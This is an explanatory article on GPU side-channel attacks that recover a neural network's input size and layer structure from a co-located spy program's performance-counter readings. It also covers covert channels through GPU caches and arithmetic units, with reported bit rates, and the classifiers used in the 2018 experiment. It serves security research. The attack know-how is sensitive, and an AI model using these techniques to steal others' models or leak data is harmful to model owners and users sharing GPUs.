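# Recovering neural network layer structure from GPU performance counters

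## Shared GPUs, profiling counters and the structure of a neural network

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out the same operation on many numbers at once. Neural networks consist largely of such operations, so most of them train and run on GPUs. Several programs can share one GPU. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that a program could estimate the number of neurons in the input layer of another program's network from its own readings of the GPU's performance counters, the hardware registers that count events such as cache misses. By 2020, an attack named Leaky DNN had recovered the types, order and settings of a network's layers, according to two surveys, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). In both attacks, a spy (the program that measures) ran on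 the same NVIDIA GPU as a victim (the program whose network the attacker wanted to learn about).

### How a GPU runs a program

A program that uses an NVIDIA GPU starts on the CPU, the computer's ordinary processor, and sends certain functions to the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general-purpose GPU programs. Each of these functions is called a GPU kernel. Launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions according to the *Programming Model* chapter of NVIDIA's CUDA guide. The threads all run the same code on different pieces of the data.

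The threads are grouped into thread blocks of equal size. Each block runs on one streaming multiprocessor (SM), a processing unit with its own arithmetic units and small caches, and usually stays there until it finishes. The SM runs the block's threads in warps of 32, and the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time.

For example, a kernel might replace every negative number in a list of 16,384 numbers with zero. With one thread per number and 256 threads per block, it has 64 blocks of eight warps each. The Tesla K40, one of the three GPUs on which Naghibijouybari and colleagues checked their attacks, has 15 SMs, so each would receive four or five blocks if the work spread evenly.

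Each SM has its own small, fast L1 cache. All the SMs share a larger L2 cache and the GPU's main memory, which is far larger and slower. On the K40, the L2 cache holds 1.5 MB and main memory holds 12 GB. If the data a thread needs isn't in the L1 cache (a cache miss), the read continues to the L2 cache and, after a second miss, to main memory. While one warp waits for its data, the SM runs another that is ready, so a GPU with enough warps loses little time to slow memory.

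### Taking turns or running together

Unless set up otherwise, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns. The GPU gives each program in rotation a time slice, during which that program has the whole GPU to itself. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues describe this time-slicing as the default of NVIDIA's drivers and note that the company has not fully disclosed how long a slice lasts. A kernel too long for one slice stops when the slice ends and resumes in the program's next turn. CUDA calls a program's memory and pending work on the GPU its context, so the change from one program's turn to the next is a context switch. NVIDIA's *Architecture* states explicitly that work from two contexts never executes at the same moment under this scheduler.

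With the Multi-Process Service (MPS), programs no longer take turns on the GPU. NVIDIA offers it for programs too small to fill a GPU alone. Kernels from different programs then run at the same time, and may even run on the same SM, depending on how the GPU balances its load, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*. In the timelines below, V1, V2 and V3 are the victim's kernels, and S1 to S6 are the spy's short kernels.

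```
Time-slicing: one program at a time

victim   | V1 |    | V1 |    | V2 |    |
spy      |    | S1 |    | S2 |    | S3 |
         time -->

MPS: both programs at once

victim   |    V1    |     V2     | V3  |
spy      | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 |
         time -->
```

In the upper timeline, V1 needs two slices, and the spy runs in the gap between them. In the lower timeline there is no gap, and both programs use the caches and memory throughout. MPS does little to divide these resources between the programs. *GPU Concurrency* (Searles, 2021), a set of slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists memory protection among MPS's features but no guaranteed share of memory bandwidth.

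By default, an MPS server accepts programs from only one Linux user at a time, and a second user's programs wait until the first user's have finished. An administrator can lift this limit on GPUs from NVIDIA's Volta generation onwards, though NVIDIA advises checking first that the users can do without isolation from each other. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (2025) recommends MPS only for cooperating processes that effectively form one application, which a spy and its victim do not. An attack that depends on MPS therefore needs either an administrator who has set this advice aside or a system that runs both programs under one user ID, while an attack that works under time-slicing needs neither.

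### What the performance counters report

A kernel may be slow because its data keeps missing the cache or because most of the arithmetic units are idle. Performance counters let developers detect these problems, which the source code doesn't show. NVIDIA's library for reading the counters is the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface (CUPTI), which the company still maintains in 2026 as the basis for profiling tools.

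NVIDIA's CUPTI manual for the CUDA software of the period distinguishes events, which the hardware counts, from metrics, which software calculates from one or more events. Some metrics concern memory transactions, the individual reads and writes between the L2 cache and the GPU's memory. Others give a cache's hit rate, the share of requests for which the cache already held the data. Stall metrics cover the moments when a warp cannot proceed, and give the percentage of stalls due to each cause, such as an input that is not yet available or a busy arithmetic pipeline. Utilisation metrics rate how heavily a kernel used each type of arithmetic unit on a scale from 0 to 10. Some GPUs have a separate rating for the units that compute sines, cosines and exponentials.

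These numbers can be incomplete. A GPU may have counters on only some of its SMs, in which case the tool scales the result up. In the manual's example, a device has eight SMs and counters on four, so the user adds up the four counts and doubles the sum. The hardware can also count only a limited number of events at a time, so a developer who wants more has to run the kernel again and collect the rest on a second pass. This is harmless in ordinary profiling, but when a spy runs its own kernel again, the two passes measure different moments of the victim's work.

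CUPTI also limits events and metrics to one context, even when several programs are running on the GPU. A spy that requests the number of cache misses receives only those of its own kernels, although the victim's work can change that number by competing for the same cache. The exceptions are the counters for the links between a GPU and other devices. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, found that the counters for total traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, included other programs' transfers.

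In 2018 a program with normal user permissions could read the counters; NVIDIA has since given administrators the option of restricting them.

### A network written out layer by layer

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, transforms them and passes the result on. Many layers use weights, which are numbers the network learns in training, and the designer chooses everything else. *BarraCUDA* (2023) likewise distinguishes a network's architecture (the types and order of its transformations) from the parameters that training adjusts. The attacks try to recover the layer structure, which is the number, types and order of the layers and their hyperparameters, the settings that the designer fixes, such as a layer's neuron count.

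A convolutional layer moves small matrices of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Machine-learning papers often call a filter a kernel, which is unrelated to a GPU kernel. The stride is the step from one position to the next, and padding is a border of zeros around the input. In a fully connected layer, every neuron computes a weighted sum of all the inputs. A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and a max-pooling layer keeps the largest number in each small window.

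The following network sorts 32×32-pixel colour images into ten classes. The counts are for one image and leave out biases, the constants that a layer adds, one per filter or neuron.

| Layer | Hyperparameters | Output | Weights | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Convolution | 16 filters of 3×3, stride 1, padding 1 | 32×32×16 | 432 | 442,368 |
| 2. ReLU | none | 32×32×16 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Max pooling | 2×2 window, stride 2 | 16×16×16 | 0 | 0 |
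| 4. Convolution | 32 filters of 3×3, stride 1, padding 1 | 16×16×32 | 4,608 | 1,179,648 |
| 5. ReLU | none | 16×16×32 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Max pooling | 2×2 window, stride 2 | 8×8×32 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Fully connected | 128 neurons | 128 | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| 8. ReLU | none | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Fully connected | 10 neurons | 10 | 1,280 | 1,280 |

Each layer runs on the GPU as one or more kernels. Layer 2 is the kernel from the earlier example, with its 16,384 numbers.

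The number of multiplications in layer 4 follows from its settings. Its output has 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 numbers. Each is a sum of 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 products, because the 3×3 window covers all 16 input channels, so the layer performs 8,192 × 144 = 1,179,648 multiplications. Layer 7 receives 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 numbers, and each of its 128 neurons multiplies every one by a weight, which takes 2,048 × 128 = 262,144 multiplications.

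Software libraries commonly compute both kinds of layer as matrix multiplications. Layer 4 becomes a 32×144 matrix times a 144×256 matrix, and layer 7 a 128×2,048 matrix times a single column. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) describes a separate attack that exploits this, since the hyperparameters determine which matrix multiplications take place. The correspondence is less exact in practice because some libraries switch to convolution methods that use fewer multiplications but more additions.

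Layers 4 and 7 also use memory very differently. Layer 4 applies each of its weights at 256 positions in the image, whereas layer 7 uses each weight once. Layer 7 performs less than a quarter as many multiplications but fetches 57 times as many weights. At four bytes per weight, layer 4's weights take up 18 KB and layer 7's take up 1 MB, enough to fill two thirds of the K40's L2 cache. The difference shrinks when a network processes images in batches, because the GPU then reuses the weights for every image in the batch.

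Changing one hyperparameter at a time shows what each contributes. The first five rows below are versions of layer 4, and the last two are versions of layer 7.

| Version | Multiplications | Weights read | Numbers written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 filters of 3×3, stride 1 (as above) | 1,179,648 | 4,608 | 8,192 |
| 64 filters | 2,359,296 | 9,216 | 16,384 |
| filters of 5×5, padding 2 | 3,276,800 | 12,800 | 8,192 |
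| stride 2 | 294,912 | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| 128 filters and stride 2 | 1,179,648 | 18,432 | 8,192 |
| 128 neurons (as above) | 262,144 | 262,144 | 128 |
| 256 neurons | 524,288 | 524,288 | 256 |

The first and fifth rows have the same number of multiplications and the same amount of data written, and differ only in the weights read. A spy who could measure only arithmetic could not tell them apart, so it matters that CUPTI offers many different counters.

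Activation functions leave a different kind of trace. If layer 2 used a function that needs an exponential instead of ReLU, it would still read and write 16,384 numbers, but it could also use the special arithmetic units. A change in one layer also affects the layers after it. With stride 2 in layer 4, layer 7 would receive 512 numbers instead of 2,048 and do a quarter of the work. This helps an attacker, because a guess about one layer has to match the input of the next.

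### Why an owner might keep the structure secret

This small network's structure consists of nine layer types and fourteen numbers, and its weights are another 268,464 numbers. Someone who learns the structure would still need suitable data and computing time to train a working classifier.

A network's structure may still be valuable to an attacker. Yan and colleagues point out that the architecture largely determines a network's accuracy and speed, and that owners often keep it confidential. A competitor who obtained it would avoid much of the trial and error behind it. Naghibijouybari and colleagues likewise describe the internal structure as a possible trade secret. Yan and colleagues also note that knowing the architecture makes other attacks on the network easier. How much an owner could lose depends on the case. If a company trains a published design on its own data, the secret is in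 the data and the weights, and an attacker who identified the design would learn little more than which one the company used.

### What the attacker has, and what the experiments assume

Naghibijouybari and colleagues test an attacker that is weak in most respects. It has normal user permissions, which let it launch its own kernels and, at the time, read the performance counters for those kernels. It cannot access the victim's code, memory or outputs, so it cannot send the network many queries and study the answers, as many other model-stealing attacks do.

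On GPUs older than Volta, MPS placed all its clients in one address space, and NVIDIA warns in its 2025 manual that a faulty kernel could read or overwrite another program's data there. Naghibijouybari and colleagues report their results for the GeForce GTX 745, which is one of these older GPUs. Their attack relied only on the counters, so the separate address spaces of later GPUs do not by themselves remove the leak.

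The one strong requirement is that the spy and victim share a physical GPU while the victim's network is running. Naghibijouybari and colleagues assume this and refer to earlier research on how an attacker might place a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a cloud provider rents out) on the same physical server as a victim's. They call that an orthogonal problem. Treating it separately is reasonable, but it makes their success rates conditional on a step they did not carry out.

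Some commercial clouds offer shared GPUs. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* describes how customers of its Kubernetes service, which runs programs on clusters of machines, can request either time-sharing or MPS and set the maximum number of clients per GPU. But such a cluster ordinarily belongs to one customer. The programs sharing a GPU may come from different teams or from different users of that customer's service, some of whom may have reason to distrust each other. An outsider would still have to gain access to the cluster.

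## Before 2018: How one program's work changes another program's counters

A spy program receives only its own kernels' counts, but a victim program changes those counts by competing for the same caches, memory channels and arithmetic units. This competition, called contention, makes some of the spy's requests take longer or miss in the cache. If the spy repeatedly runs the same kernel on the same data, it should get nearly the same counts while it has the GPU to itself. If the counts change, another program is probably using the GPU.

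### Displaced data in the cache

Naghibijouybari and colleagues use the cache to explain the effect in *Rendered Insecure*. It takes four steps:

1. The spy's kernel reads a block of data of a known size, and the L2 cache keeps a copy.
2. The victim's kernel reads its weights and inputs. The cache needs room for them and discards some of the spy's data.
3. The spy's next kernel reads the same block again. The discarded parts are no longer in the cache, so the GPU fetches them from main memory.
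4. The counters for that kernel show more cache misses and more memory reads than before. The number of instructions is unchanged, because the spy ran the same code.

In an idealised example, the L2 cache holds 2 MB, and each of the spy's kernels rereads the same 1 MB as 32,768 32-byte units called sectors. A victim that uses 0.5 MB causes no misses, because both programs' data fit in the cache. A victim that uses 1.5 MB brings the total to 2.5 MB, which exceeds the cache's capacity by 0.5 MB. If the cache makes room by discarding only the spy's data, the spy's next kernel misses 16,384 times.

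| Victim's data | Spy's misses | Spy's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MB | 0 | 100% |
| 1 MB | 0 | 100% |
| 1.25 MB | 8,192 | 75% |
| 1.5 MB | 16,384 | 50% |
| 1.75 MB | 24,576 | 25% |
| 2 MB | 32,768 | 0% |
| 3 MB | 32,768 | 0% |

If the victim's data is between 1 MB and 2 MB, the number of misses gives its size. Zero misses mean the data is 1 MB or less, and 32,768 misses mean it is 2 MB or more.

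In the small network above, layer 4, a convolution, uses about 66 KB for its weights, input and output, so it causes no misses, and neither does the version with 64 filters. Layer 7, with 128 neurons, uses just over 1 MB and causes 272 misses. With 256 neurons it would use just over 2 MB and displace everything the spy had loaded. A layer of 512 neurons would do the same, so the spy could not use this counter to tell the two apart.

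A spy program that reread a larger block of memory would detect victims that use less memory, because its block would leave less of the cache free. But rereading a larger block takes longer, so the spy would take fewer readings per second while the victim runs.

Real caches may also discard data in an order that makes the count less informative. Suppose the cache always discards whatever has gone unused for longest, and the spy rereads its block from the beginning each time. After the 1.5 MB victim has run, the first half of the block is gone. Fetching it again pushes out the second half just before the spy gets there, so all 32,768 reads miss instead of half of them. From that count, the attacker could tell only that the victim had used more than 1 MB. An attacker can't easily work out in advance which of these patterns to expect. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal,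 Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) notes that GPU makers do not publish the full details of their hardware, and that most of what outsiders know comes from reverse engineering.

### Waiting for arithmetic units

Arithmetic units store nothing that a victim could displace. Here the spy's counters change because its warps have to wait.

Each SM has one or more warp schedulers. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, a scheduler checks every cycle which of its warps are ready, picks one and issues that warp's next instruction. Suppose the spy's kernel computes a fixed number of sines and the victim has warps under the same scheduler. A spy warp may be ready but have to wait because the scheduler picked one of the victim's warps. It may also have to wait because the unit that computes sines is busy. NVIDIA's CUPTI manual lists these as separate causes of a stall, "not selected" and "pipe busy".

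In both cases the spy executes the same number of instructions over more cycles. In an idealised example, a spy alone on a scheduler issues 1,000 instructions in 1,000 cycles. If a victim with equal demands joins it and the two alternate, the spy needs about 2,000 cycles, and its instructions per cycle fall from 1 to 0.5.

The stall metrics are harder to interpret than the cache misses because they are percentages of all stalls. If the victim makes the spy wait longer for memory, the share of stalls due to busy arithmetic units falls, even though the spy waits for those units as long as before.

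Contention for an arithmetic unit ends when the victim's instructions do, so a spy can detect it only while both programs run at the same time. On NVIDIA GPUs, this requires Multi-Process Service (MPS). But when the victim displaces the spy's data from the cache, that data stays out until the spy reads it again, so the effect can outlast the victim's turn. The 2020 attack relied on traces left by a context switch.

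### Whether the counts belong only to the spy

This explanation assumes that the GPU separates the two programs' counts correctly. CUPTI separates them by context. But according to NVIDIA's MPS documentation, all client programs on GPUs older than Volta send their work through the MPS server, which manages the hardware resources of a single context. If the counters could not distinguish between clients inside that context, the spy's readings might have included some of the victim's own cache misses.

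Naghibijouybari and colleagues, whose published results come from one of these older GPUs, attribute the signal to contention, but they report no experiment that rules out a direct leak of the victim's counts. The spy's readings would depend on the victim either way, so the difference matters more for defence than for the attack. Better separation of the counts would stop a direct leak but would not reduce contention.

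### Two programs that signal through contention

The first GPU experiments with contention used two cooperating programs, rather than an attacker and an unwilling victim, to build a covert channel. Mittal and colleagues define this as a hidden channel created on purpose, whereas a side channel arises by accident from the way a system works. A covert channel is useful to an attacker who has, for example, one program that can read secret data but has no network access, and another that can send data out.

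Naghibi Jouybari and Abu-Ghazaleh (2017) described such channels in a four-page letter, *Covert Channels on GPGPUs* (general-purpose GPUs). In October 2017, Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh followed with a full study, *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs*. They built channels on the Tesla C2075, the Tesla K40C and the Quadro M4000, three NVIDIA GPUs from successive generations.

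The researchers first had to get both programs onto the same SM. NVIDIA had not published how its GPUs place thread blocks, so they launched two kernels in which every block recorded its SM number and its start and stop times. By varying the number and size of the blocks, they worked out the placement rules. The GPU assigns the first kernel's blocks to the SMs roughly in rotation. The second kernel's blocks go wherever capacity remains, or wait if there is none. Within each SM, the GPU also assigns warps to the schedulers in rotation.

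These rules made placement easy to control. The K40C has 15 SMs with four schedulers each. If both kernels have 15 blocks of four warps, and neither uses up an SM's resources, each kernel gets one warp on every scheduler.

The first channel used the L1 constant cache, a small cache on each SM for data that a kernel only reads. On the K40C it holds 2 KB, in eight sets of four 64-byte lines, and each address can go into only one set. The sender filled an agreed set with its own data to signal a 1, or left the set alone to signal a 0. The receiver then timed its own reads from that set, which took about 112 clock cycles if the sender had displaced the receiver's data and 49 if not.

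A similar channel through the larger L2 constant cache reached about 20 kilobits per second and worked even when the two kernels were on different SMs. Another channel used the special function units, which compute functions such as sine. On the K40C, computing a sine took the receiver 18 cycles without contention and 24 with it.

Ordinary reads and writes to main memory caused no reliable slowdown, which the researchers attributed to the memory's high bandwidth. They had to use atomic operations instead, which read, change and write back a number in one indivisible step, because the GPU has a limited number of units for these.

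The basic versions were slow, partly because the two programs launched new kernels for every bit. The researchers then let the programs synchronise through spare cache sets, sent several bits at once through different sets, and finally used all the SMs in parallel. The figures below are in kilobits per second.

| Channel | C2075 | K40C | M4000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 constant cache, basic version | 33 | 42 | 42 |
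| with synchronisation | 61 | 75 | 75 |
| with synchronisation and several sets | 207 | 285 | 285 |
| with both, on all SMs | 2,800 | 4,250 | 3,700 |
| Special function units, basic version | 21 | 24 | 28 |
| on all schedulers and SMs | 380 | 1,200 | 1,300 |

At the K40C's highest rate, the sender could transmit all 268,464 weights of the small network above in about two seconds, at four bytes per weight.

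The special function units showed a threshold like the one in the cache example. The time per operation stayed flat as the researchers added warps, until there were more instructions than units to carry them out. It then rose in steps, and only for the warps under the scheduler that had received the extra warp. On the K40C, single-precision additions and multiplications never slowed visibly, because each SM has 192 units for them, compared with 32 special function units. A spy that measures arithmetic therefore has to load the units close to their limit before a victim's work affects the spy's timings.

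The study measured time, not performance counters. Its two kernels ran in separate streams (queues of work within one program) because its oldest GPU could not run kernels from different programs at the same time. It showed that contention on a GPU was strong enough to carry information, but under conditions that favored the experiment.

### Why this did not give an attack on an unwilling victim

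The sender and receiver cooperated, which a victim does not do with a spy. They agreed on a cache set, repeated each signal until it was clear, and waited for each other when they fell out of step. In one test, the receiver also claimed all of an SM's shared memory, a small store that programs manage themselves, so that no other program that needed shared memory could start on that SM. The channel then ran without errors alongside a set of standard benchmark programs.

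On ordinary processors, attackers already used a method called prime and probe, which didn't need the victim's help. The attacker fills chosen cache sets with data, lets the victim run, and then checks which sets have lost some of that data. If an encryption program looks up a table entry that depends on its key, the set that changed can reveal part of the key. In 2018 Naghibijouybari and colleagues judged this kind of attack "virtually impossible" on a GPU. Thousands of threads may be active at once, the caches are small, and the SMs switch between warps constantly. The attacker might see that a set had lost data, but any of those threads could have been responsible.

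Timing individual operations runs into the same difficulty. Mittal and colleagues give the example of a GPU that performs many encryptions in parallel. An observer can measure only the time the whole group takes, which depends largely on the slowest encryption.

GPUs also hide much of what a program does at a branch, where the next step depends on a condition. An ordinary processor executes one of the two paths, and an attacker who can tell which one learns something about the data. On a GPU, a warp whose threads need different paths goes through both, because all its threads share the same instructions. If each of the warp's 32 threads independently has a 50% chance of meeting the condition, the chance that they all need the same path is about one in two billion.

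Naghibijouybari and colleagues conclude that this source of leakage is unavailable on GPUs, which is a slight overstatement. If each thread takes the same path 99% of the time, about 72% of warps execute only that path, and the rest take longer. But a spy who wants the layer structure has little need for this leakage, because an ordinary network runs the same layers in the same order for every image.

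The third obstacle was that a spy and its victim do not always run at the same time. In the 2018 tests, CUDA kernels and screen rendering took turns on the GPU, so the spy could not observe individual operations as they happened.

Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues later used prime and probe to recover the pattern of another program's cache accesses on a GPU (*Spy in the GPU-box*), so the earlier judgement about the method no longer holds.

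### From single events to totals

In 2018, however, the researchers switched from measuring single events to measuring totals. A performance counter adds up all the misses that occur while a spy kernel runs, whichever of the victim's threads caused them. With thousands of threads, a single miss is hard to trace, but the total is larger and easier to measure.

Counter totals are well suited to recovering layer structure because a layer's size affects the total work, which the counters measure. An attacker who wants an encryption key, by contrast, needs to know which table entry the victim read. In the 2019 journal version, *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues note that Intel's integrated GPUs, as well as NVIDIA's, offer programs counters that other programs on the GPU can affect. Intel's include counters for stall time and memory throughput.

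One of the 2018 experiments shows that counter totals can reveal a lot about another program's work. Naghibijouybari and colleagues ran a CUDA spy while a browser on the same GPU opened the front pages of 200 popular websites, ten times each. The spy's kernels read data through the texture cache, which the browser also used to draw its pages. A classifier identified the website from changes in the spy's counters over time, mainly those for the L2 cache and main memory. Its average precision was 93%, even though the spy and the browser's drawing never ran at the same moment. However, the classifier only had to choose among 200 sites, and it had been trained on other recordings of each one.

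Different causes can produce the same counter total. For example, the two versions of layer 4 need the same number of multiplications. A third program can also raise the spy's misses. The attacker therefore needs several counters and a set of recordings from victims whose structure is already known. The same researchers later used this approach to estimate the number of neurons in an input layer.

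## 2018: Estimating the input size of a small network

In a 2018 experiment, Naghibijouybari and colleagues trained a small neural network on a GPU while a spy program ran beside it, and tried to infer the number of neurons in the network's input layer from the spy's counters. They recorded traces for networks of known size, trained classifiers on most of these traces, and tested them on the rest. The best classifier identified the correct size for about 86% of the test traces. The researchers did not report how many sizes it had to choose between, so it is hard to judge how good that result is.

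### The victim program

The victim program came from Rodinia, a collection of programs for measuring the performance of computers with GPUs and other accelerators. According to Rodinia's *Back Propogation*, the program trains a layered network in two phases. In the forward phase, it calculates each layer's output from the previous layer's output. In the backward phase, it compares the final output with the desired one and passes the error back through the layers to adjust the weights.

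This network is much simpler than the nine-layer example above. LLVM, a compiler project, keeps a version of the program with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 16 neurons and a single output neuron. Naghibijouybari and colleagues don't give the size of either layer. If they used the same sizes, each additional input neuron added 16 weights. The table leaves out biases.

| Input neurons | Weights | Memory at four bytes per weight |
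|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,040 | 4 KB |
| 1,024 | 16,400 | 64 KB |
| 4,096 | 65,552 | 256 KB |
| 16,384 | 262,160 | 1 MB |
| 65,536 | 1,048,592 | 4 MB |

The researchers varied the size of the input layer from 64 neurons (the first row of the table) to 65,536 (the last row) and reported no other change to the network.

The smaller networks would be hard to tell apart by cache misses alone. In the idealised example of the previous section, the spy rereads 1 MB from a 2 MB cache, and a victim that uses less than 1 MB displaces nothing. Networks with 64 and 4,096 inputs would therefore both cause zero misses. To distinguish them, the spy would need another clue, such as how long the victim ran or how busy it kept the arithmetic units.

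### The spy and its traces

The two programs shared the GPU through MPS. The researchers used the placement rules from their 2017 study of covert channels to put at least one of the spy's thread blocks on every SM. Some of the spy's warps read from various cache sets or from main memory while others kept the arithmetic units busy, so a single spy kernel was exposed to several kinds of contention at once.

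The researchers launched several hundred of these spy kernels in a row, enough to cover one victim kernel, and noted that a longer victim would need more. They read the counters at the end of each spy kernel. Each trace in their data set covers 100 spy kernels, so a trace of five counters would contain 500 readings. They recorded ten traces for each input size.

The researchers ran both programs themselves and knew when the victim would start. An attacker would have to find the right 100 kernels in a longer recording, which the experiment did not test.

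The researchers checked three GPUs, the GTX 745, the K40 and a Titan V, but published scores only for the GTX 745. They did not test whether a classifier trained on one GPU would work on traces from another.

### From 100 readings to a few statistics

The researchers had already faced the problem of comparing traces in their experiments on websites. There they first tried dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series until they match as closely as possible. It took too much computation, so they summarised each series in a few statistics instead, and this turned out to be more accurate as well. They used the same approach for the neural network, with seven statistics for each counter:

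- the minimum, maximum and mean of the readings
- the standard deviation, which measures how far the readings typically lie from the mean
- the slope, which is positive if the readings tend to rise over the course of the trace
- the skew, which is high if most readings are low and a few are much higher
- the kurtosis, which is high if a few readings lie very far from the mean in either direction

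The last two have similar formulas:

```
skew     = average of ((reading - mean) / standard deviation)^3
kurtosis = average of ((reading - mean) / standard deviation)^4
```

As an idealised example, suppose each spy kernel counts 2,000 cache misses while the victim is idle and 12,000 while it runs. The first four rows below show victims that run during different numbers of the spy's 100 kernels. The last row shows a victim that causes 22,000 misses per kernel.

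| Spy kernels affected | Misses while the victim runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,000 | 2,500 | 2,179 | 4.1 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 12,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2.7 | 8.1 |

A victim that affects 20 kernels moderately and one that affects 10 kernels strongly both give a mean of 4,000, but their skews are 1.5 and 2.7. In this simple case, the mean and standard deviation depend on how long the victim runs and how many misses it causes, while skew and kurtosis depend only on how long it runs.

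Of these statistics, only the slope depends on the order of the spy's 100 readings. Naghibijouybari and colleagues kept some of the order by dividing each trace into segments, but the method was still unsuited to recovering the order of the layers. To recover a sequence of layers, the 2020 attack had to classify the readings in order.

### The counters that ranked highest

Some statistics help more than others to tell the sizes apart. In the 2019 journal version, Naghibijouybari and colleagues explain that they ranked them by information gain and built the classifier from the top 20. Information gain is the amount by which knowing one statistic reduces the uncertainty about the network's size:

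```
uncertainty      = -(sum of p x log2(p) over all sizes)
information gain = uncertainty before - average uncertainty after
```

Here p is the probability of each size. With eight equally likely sizes, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If a high mean always indicated one of the four largest sizes and a low mean one of the four smallest, knowing the mean would leave four possible sizes, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so its information gain would be 1 bit.

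The table gives the counters with the highest-ranking statistics. The descriptions draw partly on NVIDIA's *Profiler User’s Guide*.

| Counter | What it measures | Highest-ranking statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Device memory write transactions | writes from the L2 cache to main memory | skew, standard deviation, mean, kurtosis |
| Memory read sectors | read requests sent to main memory | skew, kurtosis |
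| Unified cache throughput | bytes per second through the combined L1 and texture cache | skew, standard deviation |
| Issue stalls | moments when a warp cannot issue its next instruction | skew, standard deviation |
| L2 read and write misses | requests for which the L2 cache lacked the data | kurtosis |

The researchers had expected cache and memory counters to rank high because a program running alongside affects these most. They considered issue stalls important because stalls reflect contention for both memory and arithmetic units.

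It is less obvious why memory writes are the most useful counter, since the spy presumably writes about the same amount each time. One possible explanation is that the L2 cache can hold written data and send it to main memory only when it needs the space. A victim that filled the cache would then cause more of these writes during the spy's kernels.

Every counter in the table has skew or kurtosis among its best statistics, while the mean appears only once. If the real traces resembled the idealised ones above, the classifiers may have relied largely on how long the victim ran. The published results can't confirm this, because noise and changes in the victim's activity between training phases also affect skew and kurtosis.

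### Three ways to classify a trace

The researchers tried three standard classifiers, and the 3-nearest-neighbour method did best. It stores all the training traces. Given a new trace, it finds the three stored traces with the most similar statistics and takes a majority vote.

The following invented example has two traces for each of three sizes. To keep it short, each trace has six readings, in thousands of cache misses, and the method uses only the mean and the maximum. The readings in the new trace are 2, 7, 7, 4, 2 and 2, so the mean is 4 and the maximum is 7.

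| Input neurons | Readings | Mean | Maximum | Distance from the new trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1, 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.83 |
| 1,024 | 2, 6, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.41 |
| 4,096 | 2, 8, 8, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 2, 9, 9, 6, 2, 2 | 5 | 9 | 2.24 |
| 16,384 | 2, 12, 12, 11, 3, 2 | 7 | 12 | 5.83 |
| 16,384 | 2, 13, 13, 12, 6, 2 | 8 | 13 | 7.21 |

The distance combines the differences in both statistics. For the second recording, the means and maxima each differ by 1, so the distance is the square root of 1² + 1², or 1.41. The three nearest recordings have distances of 1.00, 1.41 and 2.24. Two of them come from networks with 4,096 inputs and one from a network with 1,024, so the estimated input size is 4,096.

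With real counters, a throughput in billions of bytes per second would completely outweigh a skew of 2 in a distance calculation, so researchers usually rescale the statistics first. Naghibijouybari and colleagues do not mention rescaling.

Gaussian naive Bayes summarizes the training traces for each size instead of comparing individual traces. It calculates the average and spread of each statistic, and assumes that new values will follow a bell curve around that average. It then picks the size under which the new trace's values are most probable. In the example, the average maximum is 5.5 for 1,024 inputs and 8.5 for 4,096, so the new trace's maximum of 7 is equally far from both. But its mean of 4 is closer to 4.5, the average for 4,096 inputs, than to 2.5, the average for 1,024. Since the spreads are equal, naive Bayes also predicts 4,096.

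The method is "naive" because it treats the statistics as independent, which they clearly aren't here. The skew and kurtosis of the same counter rise and fall together in the earlier table, so naive Bayes would count much the same evidence twice.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the mean is above 3.5, until it reaches a size. The trees differ because each is trained on a random selection of the training traces, and its tests are chosen from random subsets of the statistics. The forest predicts the size that most trees reach.

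None of the three methods can output an input size that was missing from the training traces. For a trace from a network with 6,000 inputs, the nearest-neighbour method in the example would still return 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384.

### The results

The researchers used 10-fold cross-validation. They divided the traces into ten parts, trained each classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once. For each test trace, the training data usually included about nine other recordings of a network of exactly the same size.

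They scored the answers by precision, recall and F-measure. Suppose a classifier recognises nine of the ten traces from networks with 4,096 inputs, and also gives this answer for three traces from smaller networks. Its recall for this size is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its precision is 9 out of 12, or 75%, because three of its twelve answers of "4,096" are wrong. The F-measure combines the two:

```
F-measure = 2 x precision x recall / (precision + recall)
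          = 2 x 0.75 x 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90)
          = 0.82
```

These are the average scores in percent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 81.0 (16.1) | 80.0 (21.6) | 80.0 (18.5) |
| 3-nearest-neighbour | 88.6 (13.1) | 86.3 (7.8) | 86.6 (6.6) |
| Random forest | 87.3 (16.3) | 85.0 (5.3) | 85.5 (9.2) |

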